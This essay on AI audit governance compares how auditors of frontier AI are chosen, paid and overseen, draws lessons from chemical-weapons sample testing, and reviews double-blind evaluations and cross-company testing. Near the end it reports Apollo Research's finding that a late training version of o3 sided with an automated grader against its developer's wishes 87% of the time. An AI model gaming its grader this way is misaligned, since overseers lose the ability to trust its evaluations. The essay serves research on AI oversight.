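An evaluator that hopes to be chosen again has a reason to please whoever chooses it, but that doesn't have to be the company under evaluation. A learner driver pays for a driving test, for example, but the state appoints the examiner. The payment does little harm because the examiner gains nothing by passing bad drivers.

A law can give different people the power to choose an auditor, pay it, dismiss it and read its full report. The table compares five ways of dividing these powers.

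| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | Who sees the full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company hires | The company | The company | The company | The company, which may publish a redacted copy |
| Licensed list | The company, from the list | The company | The company; the government can also withdraw the licence | The company, and sometimes the government |
| Levy and assignment | A fund or public board | All the companies, through a levy | The fund or board | The company and the fund or a regulator |
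| Government inspectors | The government | Taxpayers, or the companies through compulsory fees | The government | The government, and usually the company |
| Insurer | The insurer, though the company may choose the insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer | The insurer, and seldom the public |

Who can dismiss an auditor matters as much as who chooses it. If a regulator assigns the auditor but the company can dismiss it after one harsh report, the auditor still has to please the company.

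### The company hires its own auditor

This is how most private evaluators of AI get their work today, and it has practical advantages. It needs no new law, and a company can quickly bring in people who understand its systems. The company may also be more open with an auditor it trusts.

Financial auditing is the best-known precedent. After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which took the hiring of auditors away from the managers of listed companies and gave it to a committee of independent directors. Those directors answer to shareholders, who lose money if the accounts are false. An AI company's directors also answer to shareholders, but most of the people a dangerous AI system could hurt own no shares in the company. Such a committee therefore protects investors against false accounts better than it protects the public against an unsafe model.

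The White House accord of 29 September 2026 takes a similar approach. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Its terms are loose enough that companies can probably satisfy them with auditors they choose and pay themselves.

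Illinois's frontier AI law requires outside audits, while California's and New York's laws do not, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party to audit them every year. The auditor will check whether the developer has complied with the law and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

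The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a version from before final passage, applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. It is unclear whether a business partnership like the one between Anthropic and Accenture would count as such an interest.

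Under the same text, the auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, though the developer may require it to read documents on site and may restrict note-taking. The report must list the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they had. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state, and the attorney general is also entitled only to a redacted version.

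The audit mainly checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. The law requires each developer to write and follow one, but lets the developer set the risk thresholds in it. A company with lax thresholds could therefore pass an honest audit.

In September 2026, California enacted a law that regulates auditors of AI systems (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From January 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell audits of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. They cannot audit their own work, or accept an audit if an interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such an interest, so the company can still choose and pay its auditor.

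People working on one of these audits may not negotiate for a job with the company at the same time. If METR's assessment had been an audit of this kind, this rule would have excluded the METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic. Earlier drafts also barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final law does not. The auditor must give its report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting instead.

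The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to using qualified independent external evaluators, in addition to their own tests, for models that pose systemic risks. They can skip the external evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and find no suitable evaluator. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

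Under the code, evaluators should be independent of the company, but the company appoints them and the code provides no other source of funding. The exception for companies that search for a suitable evaluator and find none could matter a great deal while there are so few evaluators. A company that offers low fees or restrictive terms may get no suitable applicants.

### The company chooses from a licensed list

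Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay in AI Frontiers, describes how they would work. The government decides what level of safety it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company must buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the government holds the regulators accountable for the results. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, developed a similar plan, and the non-profit Fathom turned it into model legislation.

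The best argument for such a system is that private organisations are closer to the technology than legislators are. They can revise their methods when the models change, and compete to find better methods. But if companies choose and pay the private regulators, the regulators may compete by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies can. In Hadfield's plan, the government is supposed to prevent this by withdrawing the licence of any regulator whose clients cause too much harm.

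That works better for common accidents than for rare catastrophes. Suppose one regulator's only client has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another's has a 0.1% chance. After five years, the first client still has about a 95% chance of a clean record, compared with 99.5% for the second. The first regulator tolerates ten times the risk, but the government will probably see no difference in the results. It would have to examine the regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise the system was meant to make unnecessary.

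European makers of medical devices choose and pay inspection bodies from a list of government-approved organisations. This lets new devices reach patients without a large state agency to examine them all. However, the German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it too, but a French appeal court found the certifier negligent in 2021.

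An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supports licensed verifiers for AI by pointing out that Boeing would not decide alone whether an aircraft with a structural fault was ready to fly. But Boeing is an awkward example, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated much of the work of certifying aircraft to the manufacturers' own employees. The FAA has too few engineers to do everything itself. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed the staff who acted for the FAA, under the agency's supervision.

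Two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down because of a faulty sensor reading. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had experienced undue pressure.

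Supporters of delegation can point to the excellent safety record of American airlines in the years before the crashes. Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each employee who would act on the agency's behalf. A separate AI verifier would be less dependent than those employees because its staff would not work for the company they assessed, but it would still depend on that company for income.

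California's SB 813 creates a voluntary version of the licensed list. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, although AI Frontiers describes it as having failed. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, says it takes effect on 1 January. Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to draw up criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but not a fee that depends on the result. It should also be free from the company's control, and must report changes in its funding sources that bear on its independence.

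No company has to use an IVO, and the signed law gives companies little reason to. Under an earlier version of the bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless an injured person proved otherwise. That would have encouraged companies to seek certification, but also to look for the easiest certifier. Under the signed law, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but does not decide it. AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut is trying something similar in a pilot with up to five IVOs. Fathom itself thinks voluntary schemes are suitable only for lesser harms, and its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that participation should be compulsory where the risk is catastrophic.

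### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would require the largest AI developers to retain an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. It would apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years. The IVO would judge whether the company's precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate, which goes well beyond checking whether the company had followed its own framework.

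The IVO would send a report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. Simultaneous delivery improves on the Illinois procedure because the company could not redact a finding before officials saw it. The government could also review disputed redactions in the public version and order another assessment to check the IVO's findings.

The licensing rules would partly counteract an IVO's wish to please its client. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe. It could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company did not carry out. This would give an IVO a reason to report weaknesses, and perhaps to protect itself by listing so many that readers overlooked the serious ones.

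The bill would also shield licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, unless victims could prove by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Some protection may be needed to get organisations to accept the work, because a single claim could ruin them. But under the bill, an IVO could lose its licence for a careless assessment and still owe the victims nothing.

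The bill's section on IVOs does not stop a company from replacing one whose reports it dislikes. The Commerce Department could forbid this in the conflict-of-interest rules that the bill requires within 180 days of becoming law. The Government Accountability Office would also report every year on how independent the IVOs are from the AI industry.

The federal bill HB 9925 would require an annual compliance audit for developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. The audit terms closely resemble those in Illinois. The bill would also override new state duties on third-party audits, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill went to committee on 23 July 2026. It was still there in early September.

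### Four levels of assurance

A licence shows that an auditor is qualified, but not how much of the company's work the auditor was able to examine. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mainly describe a particular system. The second level requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

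Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They do not think anyone can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

Changing who pays would not raise the level of an audit. A publicly funded auditor can still miss a hidden failure if it sees only what the company hands over. An auditor with complete access may find the failure but play it down to keep the contract. The levels would at least stop a company from presenting a shallow audit as a thorough one.

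Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. They also want audit findings to lapse when a model or its use changes significantly, with continuous monitoring between major reviews. This makes sense for systems that change within weeks. But continuous monitoring requires auditors who know the company well, which would make frequent rotation more expensive.

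The paper does not settle who should pay, but it says people should "urgently" explore alternatives that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Its authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, all of which could gain work if audits became compulsory. This is a reason for caution about the claim that the world needs many more audits, but less of a reason to distrust the proposal for an overseer, which would make the authors' work harder.

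### A common fund assigns the auditor

A public board or an independent fund could appoint the auditor instead. After the 2008 financial crisis, Senator Al Franken proposed such a board for credit ratings. Companies that issued complex investments would still have paid for the ratings, but the board would have chosen the agency that gave each investment its first rating. It could have assigned agencies by lottery or rotation, and given more work to accurate ones. Issuers could have bought other ratings, but only in addition to the assigned one.

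The US Senate approved the amendment by 64 votes to 35 in May 2010. The final Dodd-Frank Act required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first. The commission published its study in 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013, but never introduced such a system. Critics had warned that agencies with a guaranteed share of the work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might treat an assigned rating as an official endorsement. Giving more work to accurate agencies would help with the first problem, but it can take years to find out which ratings were accurate.

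The Gujarat experiment remains the best evidence for assigning auditors, although it changed several other things at once. England already assigns auditors on a much larger scale. Public Sector Audit Appointments, a company that the Local Government Association set up, appoints auditors for almost all councils and sets the fees that councils pay. Those councils therefore can't threaten to replace an auditor who criticises their accounts.

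However, independence did not ensure that audits were finished on time. By the September 2023 deadline, auditors had finished only five of 467 audits of local bodies' accounts for the previous financial year. The causes included low fees and a shortage of qualified auditors. AI has even fewer evaluators, so a fund that set its fees too low could easily have the same problem.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a similar fund for AI. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so a company that invested $100 billion a year would contribute $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, decide which evaluators were qualified, and select and pay them. It would also move evaluators to a different company after a set period. Evaluators could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

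Capital spending is a poor basis for the levy, because a developer that rents its computing power may own few data centres. The FRONTIER Act bases its thresholds on total spending on AI development, and a levy on that spending would be harder to avoid. The plan also relies on the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, to start the fund. If contributions remained voluntary, a company could threaten to leave the fund after an unfavourable report, which it could not do under a compulsory levy.

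A lottery works less well when few evaluators are suitable. If only two teams can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, each company will soon know both teams, and each team will expect to be assigned to the company again. A board would also have to choose evaluators with expertise in the subject, and companies could try to influence its choices. But it is harder for a company to persuade a board that answers to the public than to decline to renew an evaluator's contract. Congress could combine this approach with the FRONTIER Act by letting the Commerce Department assign a licensed IVO to each company. The companies would still pay, but IVOs would not have to compete for their approval.

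### Government inspectors

Since the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants. The operator must give them free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, and its staff may not announce an inspector's arrival. Resident inspectors normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years. The nuclear industry funds most of the NRC's budget through compulsory fees, but an operator can't choose its inspectors or withhold their pay.

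An NRC inspector has a legal right to enter a plant, which the embedded evaluators at AI companies lack, and the NRC can order the plant to shut down. Of the five arrangements, this one does the most to solve the problem of future access, because an inspector who writes a harsh report still has the right to return.

Government inspection can still be influenced by the government's own interests. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressurised water. Resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had worked at the plant for years without recognising the damage. A few months before the discovery, NRC staff had considered ordering the plant to shut by the end of 2001 for an inspection, but they let it run until February.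 The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the operator's financial losses had strongly influenced this decision.

Government inspectors of AI would face the same political pressures as the existing AI institutes. They would also be harder to recruit than nuclear inspectors, because nuclear plants change slowly and the US Navy has trained many people who understand reactors. A government could station a small team at each AI company, with a legal right of access, and hire outside specialists for particular tests.

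### An insurer assesses the risk

An insurer has a reason to look for faults because it pays if something goes wrong. Koivula and Tlaie describe how a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, which grew into the first of the TÜV inspection organisations. In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began similar work in 1866. If its inspector overlooked a crack, the company could have to pay for damage that far exceeded its fee.

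AI Frontiers proposes applying the same incentive to AI by requiring developers to buy liability insurance. A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would risk its own capital, whereas a lenient auditor mainly risks its licence and reputation. Fortune (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, the lead author of the paper on assurance levels, has also suggested that insurers, investors and large customers could push AI companies to accept audits. The AI Underwriting Company, which helps to fund his institute, stands to gain if they do.

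Insurers can do this only if they can judge the risk. Boilers burst often enough in the nineteenth century for insurers to learn which faults mattered, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers often can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. Even then, according to CSIS, insurers had no system for verifying customers' security that would have let them reduce the risk as well as charge for it.

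Many insurers have responded to AI by limiting their cover. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* reports that new standard forms for excluding AI from policies took effect in January 2026, and that policies explicitly covering it are still rare. These policies mainly concern businesses that use AI. Insuring the developers of the most powerful models would be harder, since one faulty model could harm thousands of customers at once, while one boiler explosion doesn't usually cause others.

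Even a perfectly informed insurer would spend too little on preventing a catastrophe larger than its resources. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. An insurer with $50 billion would go bankrupt after paying that much, so its expected loss is only $50 million a year. If an inspection halved the risk, it would save society an expected $500 million a year but save the insurer only $25 million. The insurer would refuse to pay $100 million for that inspection, although it would be well worth that to society.

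Higher premiums can't solve this, because the problem is the insurer's limited ability to pay. Koivula and Tlaie also doubt that insurance would work without strong liability laws, since an insurer has nothing to pay if victims cannot successfully sue the developer. AI Frontiers' proposal is therefore more convincing for serious but limited harms, such as a cyberattack that costs a few billion dollars, than for the loss of a city.

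The liability rules for American nuclear power offer a partial answer. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, requires the operator of a large nuclear plant to buy $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the extra cost, up to a total of about $16 billion. Congress would have to decide how to compensate victims for anything beyond that.

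The shared bill gives each owner a reason to care whether the others' plants are safe. A similar scheme for AI might persuade competitors to demand proper audits of one another. But it could also give them all a reason to deny that a model had caused a disaster, since they would all have to pay. The United States has never relied on nuclear insurance alone, and the NRC's resident inspectors work at the plants the insurers cover.

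## Which checks work whoever does the measuring?

Changing who chooses and pays the evaluator doesn't help much if nearly everyone qualified has a stake in the result. Chemical-weapons analysis has this problem because many of the chemists who can identify a nerve agent work for armed forces. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) uses them anyway, but arranges their work so that it would probably detect a biased or careless analysis.

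The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries. Judging by their names, about two-thirds belong to armed forces or defence organisations. The list includes laboratories in Russia, China, Iran, Britain and the United States, whose governments rarely want the same result.

### How the OPCW handles a sample

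Inspectors split each sample into eight portions, according to OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*. They give one to the state under inspection, use two for analysis on site and keep five in case outside laboratories need them. The state can therefore test its own portion if it disputes the result. If a sample goes to outside laboratories, at least two of them analyse it.

OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) describes a rehearsal of the whole process. A laboratory in Singapore prepared a liquid, and the OPCW's team leader split it into vials, sealed them and packed them. The container travelled by air to Luxembourg and then by road, with an OPCW escort, to the organisation's own laboratory in the Netherlands. Staff there checked the seals and weighed the vials to make sure nobody had opened one or removed anything. A chain of custody is a record of who held a sample at each stage.

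The OPCW laboratory had prepared two other kinds of vial that looked just like the real sample. The blank contained a similar liquid with none of the chemicals listed in the weapons treaty. The spiked control contained a listed chemical that the OPCW had added. Laboratories in Britain, South Africa and the United States each received one vial of each kind and had 14 days to report.

All three laboratories found the chemical in the control, and none reported anything in the blank. They also found the same listed chemical in the real sample. One laboratory reported a second chemical there, which it had detected only after concentrating the liquid considerably.

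Suppose one of these laboratories had wanted to protect an ally by hiding what was in the real sample. It would have found chemicals in two vials and nothing in the third. If it couldn't tell which of the two was the control, it would have had a 50% chance of leaving out the chemical the OPCW had added, which would have exposed it. A laboratory that knows which weapon inspectors suspect can guess better, and the main protection is then the other laboratory's report.

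A second laboratory also guards against honest mistakes. If each laboratory wrongly reports a chemical in 2% of clean samples, and their errors are independent, both will do so in only 0.04%. But if each detects 90% of real traces, both will detect only 81%, so requiring them to agree causes more misses. The OPCW has good reason to worry more about false alarms, which could lead one state to accuse another of using a banned weapon.

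### Laboratories can lose their status

A laboratory designated by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) normally has to take a proficiency test at least once a year. Its last three grades must be three As, or two As and a B. In March 2026 four laboratories, one each in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, fell short of this, and the OPCW listed them as temporarily suspended. A suspended laboratory receives no real samples.

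For the test that ended that month, a South Korean defence laboratory prepared samples containing seven chemicals and a Spanish laboratory evaluated the answers (OPCW, 2026). Of the 25 regular participants, 12 received an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D. A Hungarian military laboratory named all seven chemicals but received a D because its data did not adequately support any of them. Laboratories that make errors must explain the cause and what they have done about it before they can take the next test.

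These tests measure competence better than honesty, because a laboratory that knows it is being tested will do its best work. The hidden blanks and controls are a better check on honesty, since they accompany real samples.

### A control sample becomes a political claim

In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. A team from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) collected samples, and four OPCW-designated laboratories analysed them.

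Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, then claimed to have confidential information that the Swiss laboratory at Spiez had found BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and an ingredient used to make it. PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent* reports that he linked BZ to the arsenals of NATO countries. In OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), Ahmet Üzümcü replied that the ingredient came from the control sample. Two laboratories had reported it, as they should have.

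The control had worked, but someone who saw only part of one laboratory's results could present the control sample as evidence from the crime scene. Outsiders also had to trust the OPCW about which vial was which. The organisation does not give member states the full laboratory reports or disclose which laboratories take part. This protects the chemists from pressure but makes such a claim harder to refute in public.

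Seals and controls protect a sample only after inspectors have collected it. They could not show what happened at Douma in the two weeks before the OPCW arrived.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, announced that the United States had "physical evidence" of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia, which it blamed on Soviet-backed forces. Refugees from Laos, most of them Hmong, had described aircraft spraying a yellow material that fell like rain and made people ill. Some handed in leaves with yellow spots.

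The only laboratory evidence at that point was a single analysis. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) reports that a University of Minnesota laboratory had found trichothecenes, which are poisons made by moulds, on a leaf and stem from Cambodia. Staff at an Army medical intelligence agency thought it "ill-advised" to publicise this before anyone had confirmed it. The Minnesota laboratory later reported the toxins in four more environmental samples and in samples from about 20 people. A laboratory at Rutgers University found them in another yellow powder.

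The US Army's Chemical Systems Laboratory spent about a year developing its own reliable test, then examined more than 80 samples. It found no trichothecenes in any from Laos or Cambodia, including a powder in which Minnesota had reported relatively large amounts.

The comparisons with samples from elsewhere were also weak. *Origin of Yellow Rain* (Ashton, Meselson and colleagues, 1983) lists six positive and 57 negative environmental samples from the sites of alleged attacks. All 16 control samples from other places were negative, but if the toxins had been equally common everywhere, that would still have happened about a quarter of the time. At least nine of the controls also came from a different season, and mould varies with the weather.

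The human controls had similar problems. All nine tested negative, but they were apparently healthy, and investigators had not matched their diets to those of the alleged victims, which matters because mouldy food can contain the same toxins. The US government had not published how many alleged victims tested negative.

Joseph Rosen, the chemist who tested the Rutgers powder, also reported signs of polyethylene glycol, a synthetic industrial chemical, and argued that this ruled out a natural origin. But his sample had no secure chain of custody. A Hmong soldier reportedly scraped it off plants and gave it to an American in a refugee camp, who passed it to ABC News. ABC News sent it to a private laboratory, which moved it into new vials and sent it to Rosen. Ashton and colleagues pointed out that polyethylene glycol is common and could have contaminated the sample at any stage.

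In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, a British defence laboratory, put some yellow rain under an ordinary microscope and saw that it was almost entirely pollen. Scientists in several countries eventually examined more than 50 samples and found the same. American officials suggested that the Soviets had added pollen to help spread or retain the toxin.

Thomas Seeley, a bee expert at Yale University, proposed in 1983 that the spots were honeybee droppings. The spots matched bee droppings in size and colour, and the pollen grains in them were empty husks, as pollen is after bees digest it. In March 1984 Seeley, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and a Thai colleague watched wild bees in Thailand drop showers of yellow spots while flying too high for people to notice. Chinese scientists had already traced a similar "yellow rain" to bees in the 1970s.

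Meselson had long opposed biological weapons and had helped persuade President Nixon to renounce them, so a Soviet breach of the treaty banning them would have been unwelcome news to him. But some of the best evidence for his side came from US Army and British laboratories, and both governments had more reason to welcome proof of Soviet guilt.

The US government was still repeating the charge in 1987. Defenders of the charge argued that two of the toxins reported in a yellow powder rarely occur together in nature. The bee explanation accounts well for the yellow spots, but it can't rule out an attack with something else. Distillations, a history of science magazine, reports that Meselson's team found contradictions in the witnesses' accounts and that the liquid sometimes fell when no aircraft was in sight. Nobody can settle the rest of the dispute without sealed samples from the time.

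### Which checks carry over to AI?

An AI model is in some ways easier to share than a soil sample, because a company can make any number of exact copies. Most of the OPCW's checks have a possible equivalent for AI models.

| Check on a chemical sample | Possible equivalent for an AI system | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Split sample | Identical copies of a model for several evaluators | The company decides who receives one |
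| Chain of custody | A signed record of the version and software tested | Customers may use a different version |
| Blank | A version known to lack the dangerous ability | Nobody may be certain that it does |
| Spiked control | A version with a deliberately planted flaw | A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one |
| Proficiency test | Regular trials of evaluators on such versions | Somebody needs the power to suspend those who fail |

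Evaluators can also fix their tasks, scoring rules and pass mark before they see any results. To prove later that they didn't change them, they can publish a hash of the file that sets them out, which is a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026), a study of security tests for AI agents, locked its protocol this way. Two reviewers then independently classified 96 requests, without knowing which model each came from or how earlier graders had labelled it, and agreed on all 96. However, outsiders have only the researchers' word that the reviewers were independent and blinded, and two people can agree on every case while applying a poor definition.

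Fixing everything in advance is difficult when evaluators have to experiment to discover what a model can do. One solution is to let them practise on some tasks, then fix the prompts and the number of attempts before running the remaining tasks once.

Another evaluator could then repeat a random sample of the tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. AI models often give different answers to the same question, so the two results won't match exactly. Suppose a system gives harmful answers to 4% of requests. Two honestly run tests of 500 randomly chosen requests each would usually produce results within about 2.4 percentage points of each other. If a company reported 4% and the repeat test found 10%, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the difference.

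Repeat tests work only if the company keeps the exact version of the model that was tested and lets outsiders use it. After its exercise, the OPCW kept two spare vials in a secure archive. By contrast, METR could not run the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it.

### Testing Gemini without showing Google the questions

A company that has seen a test can prepare its model for it, which was the concern about OpenAI's access to FrontierMath. But if evaluators question a model through the company's usual service, the company receives the questions. The alternative is for the company to give evaluators the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which are what competitors would most like to steal.

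*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep both secret. AVERI, the auditing research institute that Miles Brundage runs, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with questions that no model had processed before. The questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions.

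The test ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The enclave also produces a signed record of the software it is running. Under the procedure, both sides check that record and approve each other's code. Google then loads its model and the evaluator loads its questions, both encrypted. The enclave puts the questions to the model, and in this case only AVERI could decrypt the answers and grade them.

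Code that nobody has inspected could copy the questions and send them out. The design therefore lets each side hide parts of its code only if those parts are limited to a short list of operations that can't transmit data. Rewriting Gemini's software to meet this condition was too much work for the pilot, so AVERI could not inspect all of the software and accepted the risk. The enclave was also in Google's cloud, and Google's own services signed and verified the record of the software.

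*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) claims that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That is a stronger claim than the technical report supports, though Google would probably have had to make a deliberate effort to obtain the prompts. The report's frank account of these weaknesses is more persuasive because half of its 30 authors gave Google as an affiliation.

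According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report on Gemini with qualitative findings and some small-scale measurements, and the participants published only the method. They probably left out the results because they presented the exercise as a trial of the technology, and a score from so few measurements could have misled people. AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind and other companies.

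An enclave can't stop a company from publishing only its best result either. Trask and colleagues cite a company that tried 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard and published the highest score. If all 27 had been equally good and the scores had a random error with a standard deviation of five points, the highest score would have been about ten points too high on average. The parties could prevent this by agreeing beforehand to publish every score, or at least the number of attempts.

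The method adds less than 5% to the computing required, and legal agreements and code review are a greater burden. But Flash-Lite is a small model that fits on a single chip. The largest models would need many enclaves working together, which the pilot did not include.

### Rivals test each other

Rivals can also check each other's work. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and compared those models with its own. Each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards to allow the testing, and they published the results on 27 August.

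A competitor's criticism deserves some caution, but each company could respond to the criticism and knew its own models well enough to spot an unfair test. However, both companies had an interest in showing that AI companies could check one another without a regulator.

The exchange also showed how much the results depend on the scoring. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models refused far less often but gave more wrong answers. A company that counts only wrong answers will prefer Anthropic's models, while one that counts correct answers may prefer OpenAI's. Even testers who run the tests honestly have to judge which count matters more.

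Opponents can reduce this problem by designing a study together. A company and its critics would agree beforehand on the tasks and the scoring, and each would say what result would change its mind. The physicists who offered to combine the Patriot videos with the Army's secret data wanted something similar, but the Pentagon declined. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, chose the tests in their exchange separately.

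### When a good test answers the wrong question

These checks improve how people carry out a measurement, but none ensures that it is the right one. From 1979 until early 1982, American government laboratories ran tests on yellow rain without discovering that it was mostly pollen. Better controls would have made their searches for poison more reliable, but the pollen became obvious only when someone looked at the material under a microscope. Likewise, ten AI evaluators can agree and still miss the danger if they all ask the same narrow question.

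The tested version can also differ from the one people use. A company may add instructions, filters or software tools to a model before release and update it a week later. An enclave can record which software ran during the test, but that record doesn't show that customers receive the same model.

Even versions from the same training run can behave differently. Apollo Research took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training, gave them some further training, and studied how they behaved. MINT Research reports that in one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the automated grader against its developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine versions from throughout training, along with the training data and the developer's response to warning signs. This would reveal problems that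 a test of the finished model could miss, but companies would have to give much deeper access than AVERI had to Gemini.
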